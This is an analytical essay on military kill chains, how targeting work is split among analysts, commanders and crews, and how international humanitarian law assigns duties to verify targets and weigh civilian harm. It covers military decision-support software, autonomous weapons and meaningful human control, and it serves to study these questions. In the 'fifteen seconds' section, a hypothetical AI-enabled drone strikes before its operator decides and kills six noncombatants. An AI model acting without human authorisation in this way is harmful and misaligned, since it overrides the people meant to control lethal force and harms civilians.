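# Divided Targeting Decisions and the Individual's Chance to Refuse to Kill

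## What is an engagement chain, and who takes part in it?

An engagement chain is the sequence of steps, people and machines that leads from detecting a possible target to attacking it and assessing the result. Soldiers and defence writers usually call it a kill chain. In modern armed forces, hardly anyone carries out the whole sequence. One person watches a sensor and another interprets the pictures. Others estimate the damage a bomb would do, advise on the law, give the order or release the weapon, and they may work in different countries. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch et al., 2023) cites a count of 24 stages between a government's decision to go to war and the execution of an attack. It concludes that military command has no single moral decision-maker, and that each person judges with the information available at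 their level of command at the time. Someone who doubts that an attack is right must therefore decide whether to take part with only part of the information about it.

Three rules of the laws of war matter most to that decision. Distinction, which just war theorists call discrimination, permits attacks only on combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. Military objectives are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction or capture offers a definite military advantage. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions in attack requires attackers to verify the target, to minimise civilian harm as far as is feasible, and to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be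 unlawful.

The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* illustrates proportionality with an armoured vehicle at a school. The vehicle is a military objective, so the principle of distinction does not protect it. Commanders, planners and operators must still weigh the likely harm to the people and buildings around it, and should also consider that harm when choosing a weapon.

### One strike, from detection to assessment

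The same manual divides an attack on a target that appears at short notice into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose an enemy armoured vehicle comes out of a wood before dawn, drives two kilometres and stops beside a village school.

A sensor operator on a radar aircraft first notices the vehicle as a moving mark on a road. The operator may not be able to tell an armoured vehicle from a lorry, and does not have to at the finding stage, which produces only a possible target. The operator passes this on with a time and a position. Commanders have already shaped what the operator looks for, because they set the target priorities and their staff name the areas to watch.

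To fix the target, staff in the air operations centre, the headquarters that runs the air campaign, divert a drone to take a closer look. The drone's sensor operator keeps the camera on the vehicle. An imagery analyst, perhaps on another continent, compares the video with older pictures and intercepted signals. The analyst has to identify the vehicle and locate it precisely enough for a weapon to hit it. The next people in the chain receive a label ("enemy armoured vehicle"), coordinates and an estimate of how long the vehicle will stay exposed. They may or may not be told of the analyst's doubts about the label.

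Tracking means keeping the vehicle in view while others decide. If the drone crew loses sight of it behind a building, the staff may have to fix it again, or even find it again, because the next vehicle to emerge could be a different one. The crew and the analyst watch the place longer than anyone else, so they are the most likely to see children arrive at the school.

Most of the deliberation belongs to the fourth step, which the manual calls "target". It can take longer than any other, because so many people contribute:

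- Target developers, whom the Air Force calls targeteers, set out what an attack on the vehicle would achieve. They check it against the no-strike list, which holds protected places such as hospitals, and against a second list of targets that carry special restrictions.
- Weapons specialists match a munition to the vehicle and estimate the damage it would do nearby. They work from the coordinates, the type of target and a plan of the surrounding buildings.
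- A legal adviser, in US forces a judge advocate, reads the file and advises on the law of war and on the rules of engagement. Those rules are the orders that govern the use of force in a particular operation, and they may be stricter than the law but never looser.
- The commander with authority to approve sees a summary of all this work: a few images, one or more options, a damage estimate and the lawyer's opinion.

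The commander can approve the attack, turn it down or ask for more information. By this point, much of the judgement about distinction depends on the analyst's identification. To judge proportionality, the commander must compare the specialists' damage estimate with the vehicle's importance to the wider battle, which the commander probably understands better than the specialists do.

In the engage step, the order goes to a weapon crew, here the two people in a fighter aircraft. They receive coordinates, a short description and clearance to attack. Someone must confirm once more that the target is hostile, and the crew must have received and understood the order. If their own camera can pick out the vehicle, they can compare the scene with the description, but above cloud they have only the coordinates. They have not seen the hour of drone video or the lawyer's note. After the attack, analysts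 study new images to assess whether the weapon had the intended effect and decide whether to recommend a second attack.

People far from the strike do most of the work of targeting. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018), which draws on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners, suggests that intelligence staff arguably perform roughly 85 to 90 percent of it, even though armed forces tend to class them as support. The 2011 US air campaign in Libya fits this estimate well. According to the general who commanded the US air forces for Africa, a support centre outside the theatre produced about 75 percent of her targets, about 90 percent of the pairings of weapon and target, and roughly three-quarters of the collateral damage estimates.

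### Planned and fleeting targets

The vehicle beside the school was a fleeting target, meaning that staff detected it too late to include it in a plan. The Air Force uses the term dynamic targeting for such targets and deliberate targeting for planned ones. The difference is how much warning the staff have, not whether the target can move. A convoy with a known timetable can go into a plan, while a building that analysts have watched for months may become a target only when a certain person walks in.

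Suppose instead that analysts had located the depot where the vehicle is kept at night. Target developers would study the depot as part of a larger system of supply and repair. Intelligence agencies would vet the evidence, and staff would check that an attack served the campaign's aims and complied with the law. The depot would go on a list ranked by priority, which the joint force commander, who leads all the services in the theatre, would approve in whole or in part. An approved target goes into an air tasking order, the document that assigns aircraft to missions over a set period, usually 24 hours. Detailed planning starts about 72 hours before that period begins. Five such orders are normally in progress at once, with strategists setting objectives for the latest while analysts assess the results of the earliest. At the air base, the unit's planners and intelligence specialists check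 the coordinates, fuse settings and damage estimate before the crew takes off.

When a target is fleeting, the staff may have only a few minutes for all of this, so they carry out steps simultaneously. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that working this quickly can increase the risks of mission failure, harm to friendly troops and collateral damage, because staff may give less thought to fuse settings and the direction of attack, and the nearest aircraft may be carrying a poorly suited bomb.

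*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story produced by the civilian-harm monitoring group Airwars with the AI Now Institute, follows an analyst reviewing a possible target. Software has rated a man as a probable enemy fighter, and the analyst has three minutes to review the reasons. They include machine translations from a dialect the analyst cannot read, and no translator is on duty. The analyst skips the last pieces of evidence and confirms the rating, and the command quickly signs off. The story is fiction by critics of military AI, so it is not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows how a procedure can require a review that the reviewer lacks the means to carry out.

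Warning time also affects who holds the authority to attack. Once the joint force commander has approved a planned mission, the air commander normally passes engagement authority to the crew. For a fleeting target, the authority usually stays with whichever headquarters or control aircraft has the best information, and the crew may have to wait for clearance from a controller. Certain sensitive targets need approval from above the joint force commander. The crew on a planned mission has more say over the release of the weapon, but other people did the reasoning behind the mission days earlier.

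### Networked chains

The radar aircraft, the drone and the fighter in the imagined strike formed a line, and the loss of any one of them might have ended the attack. In a networked chain, often called a kill web, commanders can combine many sensors and weapons at will, so no single sensor or weapon is essential. The Mitchell Institute (2023), a US air power think tank, favours webs because linear chains are hard to expand and easy for an enemy to break, whereas a web offers several routes to the same target. *Exploring PRC Research on Kill Chains and Kill Webs*, from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, describes another form, the kill mesh, which has so many paths that algorithms have to determine the sequence. A mesh withstands damage better than a web, but its route may be harder for people to predict.

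Governments have planned for such networks for some years. The Pentagon's version would connect the sensors of every US military service. The Pentagon compares it to Uber, whose software matches passengers with drivers, according to a Congressional Research Service report that USNI News published as *Report to Congress on Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022). Britain is building a Digital Targeting Web of sensors, "deciders" and "effectors", which are whatever acts on the decision. In the UK Ministry of Defence's example, a ship or a satellite detects a threat, and an F-35 aircraft, a drone or a cyber operation then disables it. POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, describes a hypothetical case on land. A ground radar detects a suspected tank, and the network alerts a commander that a reconnaissance drone is close enough to check. The drone confirms the tank's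 position, and the system matches the tank with the best weapon nearby, which might be another tank, an armed drone or artillery.

If the artillery is matched to the tank, the gun crew receives a location and a fire order, and may never see the tank before or after firing. Gunners have long relied on forward observers to fire at targets they cannot see. In a network, though, the crew may have no standing relationship with the people who supply the data, who can belong to another service and change from one attack to the next. A commander who does not depend on any one shooter can also send the task to a second crew if the first does not fire.

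Some developments go in the opposite direction. The Mitchell Institute expects advanced combat aircraft to carry the sensors and processing power to complete every step of a chain by themselves, and the crew of an armed drone can already find, fix and attack a vehicle with little outside help. Full networks also do not yet exist on the planned scale. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, describes the seamless connection of any sensor, decider and effector as still more a vision than an operational reality, despite significant progress in Ukraine and in the 2026 war with Iran. POST cites a statement by Ukraine's digital ministry that the DELTA system supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025.

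### Software that advises and weapons that select

Software is used in an engagement chain in two ways. A decision-support system may gather data, identify or rank targets, or recommend actions, but a person decides whether to attack. An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Neither needs artificial intelligence. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of an older decision-support program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

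*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes autonomous weapons from decision support systems by where in the chain they are used and how they lead to harm. An autonomous weapon works only while forces carry out a mission. People decide in advance what kinds of object it may attack, and the weapon applies that general decision to particular objects. If it mistakes a civilian for a combatant, the attack follows directly unless something prevents it. Forces can use decision support much earlier, from when analysts compile target lists through to damage assessment. Its mistakes cause harm only if a person accepts and acts on them.

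Whether a US Patriot air-defence missile battery counts as decision support or as an autonomous weapon depends on its setting and on the crew's orders. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages without the operator. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that a decision-support system can weaken a person's judgement as well as support it.

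By spring 2026, US forces were using decision-support software mainly in the find, fix and target steps. The principal program was Palantir's Maven Smart System. Lyngaas reported for CNN in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, demonstrated in March how Maven identifies possible targets and moves them into a workflow for military leaders to consider, which had previously taken eight or nine separate systems. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude also sifted intelligence data and flagged possible targets. Officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said that Maven helped to identify the top-priority targets in that war and choose the weapons for them.

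Fewer people may now work between a sensor and a commander. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, report that a team of 20 in a US Army corps used Maven to do the targeting work that had required 2,000 people in 2003. This was a demonstration, so it does not show how many people work on targets in an actual campaign.

According to the official account, people remained responsible for approval and engagement. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign against Iran, said in a video statement that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, DefenseScoop reported. Neither his statement nor Pentagon policy establishes how long a person spends on each decision or how much of the evidence that person sees. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for weapon designs that allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the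 use of force", but, as Lyngaas points out, it leaves the meaning of "appropriate" open.

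## What counts as a real opportunity to refuse?

People in an engagement chain can say no in at least five ways, which require different amounts of knowledge and authority. All of them could arise in the case of the armoured vehicle beside the village school.

- The fighter crew may refuse an unlawful order. Suppose the commander tells the crew to bomb the school itself, although it has no military use. The crew must refuse if the illegality would be obvious to a person of ordinary understanding in its position.
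- The drone's sensor operator may refuse on grounds of conscience. The strike on the vehicle may be lawful, but the operator believes it is wrong to take part in killing so close to children. The operator is asking to be excused, and may expect a colleague to take over the camera.
- The commander may withhold a lawful attack. The lawyer has no objection, but the commander decides that the vehicle is not worth the risk, or takes pity on the people inside it. Nobody has disobeyed, because the authority to approve an attack includes the authority to turn it down.
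- The crew may abort an attack under way. Children come out of the school after the commander has approved the strike, and the crew sees them and breaks off. A satellite-guided bomb steers itself to its coordinates once it leaves the aircraft, so the crew normally has to act before release.
- The imagery analyst may raise a doubt that obliges others to pause. The analyst reports that the vehicle could be a lorry, and a rule forbids the strike until someone has checked. The analyst does not have to show that the attack is unlawful, or even believe it. Without such a rule the report is only advice.

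Refusing and withholding can look the same from outside, since the bomb stays on the aircraft either way. The difference is whether the person already had permission not to attack. A crew that decides not to attack is withholding if it had discretion over the attack, and refusing if it is disobeying an order.

Withholding a lawful attack is easy to overlook as a form of refusal because the law does not require it. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, treats it as central to moral agency. She argues that people can feel pity or show mercy to an enemy, and so make decisions in war that no one would have programmed. If she is right, a targeting chain that stopped every unlawful attack could still take away some of the moral agency of the people in it.

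### Formal and effective opportunity

A person has a formal opportunity to refuse when they are permitted and technically able to say no. An effective opportunity also requires the knowledge, time, protection and influence to use it meaningfully. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, describes a poorly trained person who has only the formal kind. They sit at a screen showing a stream of designated targets, and must verify each one and press a button to authorise the attack. They could decline every time, but Asaro argues that someone who must decide in a hurry, or without the relevant information, may be no better than an automaton.

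Asaro was writing about autonomous weapons, and the debate over them has produced the fullest accounts of what a real decision requires. Its main term is meaningful human control. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, traces the term in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute to a 2013 report by Article 36, a British campaign group. Article 36 named three elements:

- Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects.
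- A human operator has to take a positive action to start the attack.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control*, start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who responds to a computer's indication by pressing a "fire" button "without cognitive clarity or awareness" has no substantive control.

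Governments have taken up the idea but have not agreed on what it requires. The *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to a UN transcript, Turkey commented on the group's final report that such wording sets no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control of a weapon. In November 2026 states agreed to spend two more years drafting an instrument but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

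Control over a weapon differs from a chance to refuse. Members of a firing squad may have no real chance to refuse, even though the squad is under close human control. A technician who controls very little can still refuse to load a missile. But theories of control are useful here because they describe what people need for their decisions to be more than a formality.

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) derive those needs from three jobs they think humans must keep. A "fail-safe actor" prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm. An "accountability attractor" is someone a court could hold criminally responsible for an unlawful attack. A "moral agency enactor" ensures that a moral agent, rather than a machine, decides whether people live or die. One person may do all three jobs,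 but someone who cannot intervene cannot act as a fail-safe, even if they are formally accountable.

### Six conditions

These accounts yield six conditions for an effective opportunity, although none of the authors puts them together in this way:

1. The person knows what the act will contribute to.
2. The person has enough information to doubt that the attack is right.
3. The person has time to think before the attack goes ahead.
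4. The person has the authority to stop or pause the attack, or a working means of doing so.
5. The person will not be ruined for saying no.
6. Saying no can change the outcome.

The requirements of information, time and a means of stopping come almost unchanged from the literature. Asaro requires that whoever verifies a target and initiates force have time to deliberate, suitable training and good information. Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adds the ability to notice changes since the planning stage and a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack. He also requires "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" when the attack begins, a standard that no pilot above cloud or gunner firing at a grid reference could meet.

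A person can have good reason to doubt an attack without knowing enough to approve it, so a chance to refuse requires less information than approval does. In one of Sharkey's examples, an operator sees a man firing a rifle and takes him for a fighter, but a quick look around might reveal that he is shooting at a wolf that is hunting his goats. The operator may need only a wider view and a few more seconds to doubt the attack. Sharkey worries that people under pressure build a confident story from whatever is on the screen and do not ask what is missing.

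Knowing what one's act contributes to is different from having evidence. Most writers on control have in mind an operator at the end of the chain, who knows that the button fires a weapon. Someone who labels pictures may not know whether a label will end up in a map, a database or a strike. Schwarz's general conditions for moral agency cover this case, since they require adequate knowledge and the ability to foresee the likely outcomes. A lack of such knowledge can also excuse the person afterwards. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that international criminal law punishes only those who acted with intent or knowledge, so a chain that keeps people ignorant may leave nobody to hold responsible. For Asaro, the fault then lies in the design, because he considers it irresponsible to build a system that makes people decide under such conditions.

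The sources support protection less directly. Schwarz, drawing on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, says that a moral agent's decision must be the agent's own, free of duress and undue influence. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, also says that people are not morally responsible for decisions that others coerced them into. Neither discusses courts martial, lost careers or the anger of comrades, so counting these as pressures of the same kind goes beyond what they say. "Ruined" is deliberately a strong word, because an army can fairly ask a person who refuses to explain, and may move that person to other work. Imprisoning someone for an honest but mistaken doubt would go too far, since the people best placed to notice an error would then have the most reason to keep quiet. Asaro and Article 36 both require accountability, but it is not on the list because people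 can have a chance to refuse without it. It can still give them a reason to use that chance.

The last condition adapts a definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, which Amoroso and Tamburrini quote. Himmelreich calls it "robust tracking control". A commander has such control over an outcome if there is an order that the commander can give such that:

- if the commander gives the order, the outcome occurs in all relevantly similar situations;
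- if the commander does not give it, the outcome does not occur in all relevantly similar situations.

An analyst who cannot make a strike happen still has a real opportunity to refuse if declining to confirm the label would prevent the strike. Refusal must also make a difference in similar situations, so that its effect doesn't depend on luck. If a crew's refusal saves a building only because no other aircraft had fuel that night, the crew had little control over the outcome. Refusal doesn't have to cancel the strike, and can count if it leads to a second look, a smaller bomb or an hour's delay.

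A conscientious refuser may not need this condition. The sensor operator who hands over the camera has avoided taking part in the killing, even if the strike goes ahead on time, and may want nothing more than that. But the refusal makes no difference to the children in the school. The rules of distinction and proportionality exist to protect people like them, and a refusal that only changes who carries out the attack does nothing to serve that purpose.

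Schwarz doubts that people can meet the conditions for moral agency when they work with AI-enabled weapons. She argues that they tend to trust a computer's answer, cannot see how the computer reached it, and cannot keep up with its speed. An operator who receives a dubious order from a human commander may know that commander's background and prejudices and can take them into account. The operator has much less to judge a machine's recommendation by. Her argument is strongest where software proposes a target and the operator has only seconds to decide. It is weaker for a strike that staff prepare over several days, because they have time to look for other evidence. Even then, the people who have time to check may not be the ones who have the evidence.

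### Three people in one strike

Suppose the target is the depot where the armoured vehicle is parked overnight, and displaced families have recently moved into one end of the building. An analyst labels the image, an officer approves a list that includes the depot, and a crew bombs the coordinates.

The analyst has the best evidence. A corner of the latest picture shows a line of washing, which is odd for a military depot. The analyst may have an hour to look at it and risks little by recording a doubt, since grading uncertain evidence is part of the job. But the analyst has no authority over the attack, and may not know that anyone intends to bomb the building, and so may not think the washing worth mentioning. The most promising of the five acts, raising a doubt that obliges others to pause, depends on how the doubt is recorded and passed on. If the database has a field for "depot" but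 none for "possibly inhabited", the officer will never learn of the doubt.

The officer knows what an approval leads to and can remove the depot from the list without disobeying anyone. Of the three, the officer also has the most influence over the outcome, although the depot could reappear on a later list. But the officer has little time or information. If the list has forty targets and the officer has an hour, each target gets 90 seconds, most of it spent reading a summary that other people wrote. When software has ranked the list, Sharkey expects people to favour the top-ranked target unless they have the time and attention to deliberate. A conscientious officer might spend ten minutes on the depot if something about it seemed wrong, but nothing in the summary suggests that it needs a closer look.

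The crew's position closely resembles a case in Ekelhof's *Autonomous weapons* (2018). An F-16 pilot is sent to bomb a military compound at night, in cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, a recommended weapon, an aim point and the weather forecast. The pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound, the aircraft's computer suggests when to release it, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot typically does not see the target, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse the law. If the target is fleeting, the briefing may be so short that the pilot does not even know what kind of target it is.

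This pilot has the most reliable way to stop the attack, which is not to press the switch, and knows that pressing it may kill. But the pilot has no reason to hesitate, because the briefing doesn't mention the washing line and cloud hides the building. A pilot under orders who turned back on a hunch would have to justify it to people who had all seen more evidence, and the commander could send another aircraft. Ekelhof allows that one can describe the pilot's decision as informed, provided the briefing contained enough to establish that the attack was lawful, but the crew in the depot strike would have no way of telling whether it did.

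All three people had a formal opportunity to say no, or at least "not yet". But different people had the evidence, the authority and the last chance to act, so none of the three had an effective opportunity to save the families.

### Fifteen seconds to decide

Trabucco imagines a case in which even the formal opportunity to refuse is unclear. An AI-enabled Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area and predicts that they will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds. It alerts the operators and requests authorisation to strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deciding whether to approve the strike. With one second left, the drone attacks, and six noncombatants die.

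To see what went wrong, it helps to know the scale that Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapted from Sharkey, which runs from the most human control to the least:

| Level | Who selects the target | What starts the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human | A human's action |
| 2 | A human, from a program's suggestions | A human's choice |
| 3 | A program | A human's approval |
| 4 | A program | The program, unless a supervising human overrides it |
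| 5 | A program | The program, with no further human involvement |

The drone requests approval, as a level 3 weapon would, but then attacks unless the operator vetoes the strike, as a level 4 weapon would. An operator who reads the alert could reasonably think that not responding will stop the attack. At level 3 it would, even if the operator simply hadn't finished thinking after fifteen seconds. How much time a person needs therefore depends on what happens when the time runs out. Fifteen seconds is plenty if doing nothing stops the strike, but very little if the operator has to find a reason to veto it.

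Sharkey rejects level 4 because, he argues, a short time to veto leaves no room for doubt and undermines the presumptions that protect civilians in the laws of war. He cites the US Patriot missile system as an example of the errors that demands for a fast veto can cause. It shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three pilots. Amoroso and Tamburrini are a little more permissive. They would accept a veto as sufficient only for weapons that defend against objects, such as incoming shells, and would require a higher level of control for other weapons unless states agreed on an exception.

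Trabucco herself uses the story to argue that it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had meaningful control. Developers decided how the drone would behave, and a campaign planner authorised it to strike in remote areas. Designers also influence the operator through the wording on the screen. The same person may decide differently when told there is a "95 percent probability that this is an enemy" than when told there is "one chance in twenty that it is not". Trabucco is also sceptical of Article 36's demand for a positive human action, because it would remove much of the advantage of using an autonomous weapon. Ekelhof had similarly argued, about crewed aircraft, that control is "distributed" across the targeting process and that focusing only on the person who releases the weapon misses most of the decisions.

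Devitt's proposal is an example of how people might exercise control earlier. Hospitals use advance care directives to record what patients want if they later become unable to decide. Similarly, commanders could work through simulations slowed to a human pace, then write an "advance control directive" setting out what a fast weapon may do. They would have time and expert advice, and they would not have to decide while a possible target was on the screen.

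Trabucco is right that the operator's difficulty came from earlier decisions. Designers and planners, not the operator, chose the fifteen seconds and the rule that silence would not stop the attack. They were in no hurry when they did so, and any of them could have objected. An engineer who refused to build a drone that fires without an answer might have prevented many such strikes.

But the engineer could judge only a kind of attack. Proportionality depends on the harm expected from a particular attack, and nobody at the design stage could know who would be near that vehicle on that road. SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that autonomy puts more distance in time, space and understanding between a human decision and its consequences, and moving control to an earlier stage adds to that distance. For this reason, Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise a Dutch government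 position that commanders exercise enough control at the planning stage. They reply that such control may work for targets known in advance, but it is little help with fleeting targets and leaves a weapon unrestrained after launch even if civilians appear. They would accept limits set beforehand as a substitute for later control only if the area and period were so narrow that each targeting decision could still be traced to a person.

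## Who in the chain must check the target and weigh civilian harm?

The most detailed rules on these tasks are in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to check the target and weigh civilian harm. It also requires that an attack be stopped if it turns out to be unlawful, but does not specify who must stop it. How far down the engagement chain each duty reaches matters to anyone thinking of refusing, because a legal duty to check a target gives a person a strong reason to ask questions about it, and colleagues can tell anyone without that duty that checking is not their job.

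Articles 51 and 52 of the Protocol set out the rules of distinction and proportionality. Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those expected to cause excessive civilian harm. Under Article 52, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use, but attacking it must offer an advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". If attackers doubt whether a house, a school or a place of worship is in military use, they must presume that it is not. Article 50 contains a similar presumption for people.

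Article 57 turns these prohibitions into tasks:

| Task | Who must do it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the target, 57(2)(a)(i) | Those who plan or decide | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that the Protocol permits an attack on it |
| Choose means and methods, 57(2)(a)(ii) | Those who plan or decide | Take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise civilian harm |
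| Weigh the harm, 57(2)(a)(iii) | Those who plan or decide | Refrain from launching an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive |
| Cancel or suspend, 57(2)(b) | Not specified | Stop if it "becomes apparent" that the target is unlawful or the expected harm excessive |
| Choose between targets, 57(3) | Not specified | If several targets offer a similar advantage, attack the one that endangers civilians least |

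The duty to verify requires people to make an effort to find the facts, so an honest mistake does not necessarily breach it. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that the drafters rejected a stricter version that would have required planners to "ensure" that their targets were military. Precautions are feasible if they are practically possible at the time, given both military and humanitarian needs. A commander may consider the risk to troops of gathering more information, or the need for a drone elsewhere. The duty to cancel, by contrast, arises only when the problem has become apparent, so someone who receives no new information may never come under it.

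### How far down the chain do the duties reach?

At the conference that drafted the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically carry out these precautions. The British military manual instead assigns responsibility to anyone with any discretion in how the attack proceeds, from commanders-in-chief and their planning staff to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. Sari considers this the better view and the dominant one among states today. Switzerland attached a reservation to this part of Article 57 when it ratified the treaty in 1982, but withdrew it in 2005.

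In the strike on the armoured vehicle beside the village school, the Swiss and Austrian reading would place the duties on the commander and perhaps a few senior staff. The British test would also cover the targeteers and weapons specialists, and the fighter crew to the extent that it can choose, for example, the direction of attack. A crew ordered to drop a particular bomb on particular coordinates at a set time has almost no discretion, and so almost no duty to verify. The imagery analyst is a harder case because the analyst's label may determine whether the strike happens, but an analyst who does not know that anyone intends a strike can hardly be said to plan it.

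The duty to cancel or suspend an attack probably applies to more people, since its text omits the phrase about planning and deciding. According to a 1973 commentary on the draft treaty, which Sari cites, the people who launch an attack needed their own rule because earlier observations might have been partly wrong or the situation might have changed. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, therefore reads the rule as a personal duty of every member of the armed forces who, during an operation, learns information that the planners did not have. In his example, an aircrew ordered to destroy a command centre sees a protective emblem, such as a red cross, on the building. The crew must suspend the attack, report what it has seen and ask for confirmation. If no further information shows that the building is military, the crew must not attack.

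Quéguiner also gives two examples from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. In the first, a pilot who had launched a weapon at a radar noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon away to explode in some woods. In the second, NATO aircraft had already attacked a convoy several times when planners began to wonder whether it was military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large groups. The planners halted the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. It reported a mixture of military and civilian vehicles, and NATO called off the attacks. Quéguiner approves of the pause but adds that it does not excuse the planners for not having those doubts before the first bombs fell.

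Other lawyers think the duty cannot work this way for proportionality. The main source of this view is the 1982 commentary on the Protocol by Michael Bothe, Karl Josef Partsch and Waldemar Solf. A coordinated operation depends on speed and discipline, and would break down if each pilot or tank driver stopped to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Each would also be judging a single strike, when the test should apply to the whole operation. Suppose commanders decide to destroy every bridge over a river to halt an enemy advance. Destroying one bridge gains little while the others stand, so the harm at that bridge may look excessive to the driver who fires on it, even if the operation as a whole is proportionate. On this view, only those who gave the orders would be criminally responsible for a disproportionate attack.

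Quéguiner replies that Article 57(2)(b) exists because planners make mistakes and circumstances change. If a tank driver sees that fleeing civilians have taken shelter under the bridge, he cannot assume that the planners allowed for them. He must at least hold his fire until they can leave, or ask his superiors to confirm the order in light of what he has seen.

The objection about the bridges is a good reason not to let the driver make the final judgement, but Quéguiner's driver does not have to make it. He only has to notice something the planners may not have known, and pause long enough to ask. The treaty lets him do this because it provides for suspending an attack as well as cancelling it. But the rule applies when it becomes "apparent" that the expected harm would be excessive, and the driver has learned only that the harm will be greater than he thought. Quéguiner in effect treats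 a serious change in the facts as enough to require a pause. This reading is sensible when one person sees the civilians and another knows the plan, but a lawyer who reads the words strictly could reject it.

### States outside the treaty

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel never signed it, so Article 57 does not bind any of the three as a treaty rule.

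They are still bound by customary international law, which arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, published a study of these customs in 2005. The study lists proportionality as Rule 14 and the precautions in attack as Rules 15 to 21, including the duties to verify targets and to cancel or suspend unlawful attacks. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol called the requirement to identify targets new, whereas Quéguiner argues that it put existing law into writing. The duty to verify is now widely accepted as custom. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers it likely that the duty also applies in wars between a state and an armed group.

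American and Israeli sources support this. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* requires attackers to confirm that the person or object they are about to attack is the intended target. The first precaution it lists is to review the accuracy and reliability of the information suggesting that the target is military. In a 2006 case about targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court required "information which has been most thoroughly verified" about a civilian's identity and activity before forces could attack that person for taking part in hostilities.

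The customary rules are less specific about who must do the work. In the ICRC's wording, the duties to verify targets, assess the expected harm and cancel unlawful attacks fall on "each party to the conflict". A state outside the Protocol must make sure that someone carries out these tasks, but the customary rules do not divide them among commanders, analysts and crews, so the state has to do so in its own manuals and orders.

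### When is a target fully checked?

Sari divides verification into four parts. The attacker gathers information about a possible target, assesses how reliable the information is, and decides whether the target belongs to a category that forces may legally attack. The last part, which he calls individuation, is to confirm that the weapon is about to hit the same target that the staff checked.

The duty to verify applies to each target individually. A commander may know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object on the screen is a launcher or a lorry. International courts have taken the same approach. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the appeals judges refused to infer that attacks were lawful from the character of the zones where they took place, and required a case-by-case assessment of the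 people and objects attacked.

For a planned strike, staff carry out the first three parts while they prepare the target file for the commander's approval. But as Sari points out, they and the commander have judged only a file, possibly weeks before the attack. The duty is complete only when someone positively identifies the actual person or object immediately before the attack. For a fleeting target, tracking keeps the identification valid until the attack. The Danish and Norwegian manuals state that putting a target on an approved list does not complete the check. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective when the unit moves elsewhere.

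Sari cites Ekelhof's observation that a single intelligence source may be enough for a formal positive identification without showing that the object is a lawful target. For example, a crew might correctly confirm that it has found the building it was assigned, even though the building stopped being a headquarters a week earlier.

States differ on how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Britain gives a target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial. Norway requires the target to be more likely lawful than not, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief that goes beyond speculation. Sari thinks the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and the danger of a wrong identification, rather than on a fixed threshold. His approach is reasonable, but it makes targeting decisions harder to divide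 among several people, because an analyst who does not know how valuable the target is cannot tell how much doubt is acceptable.

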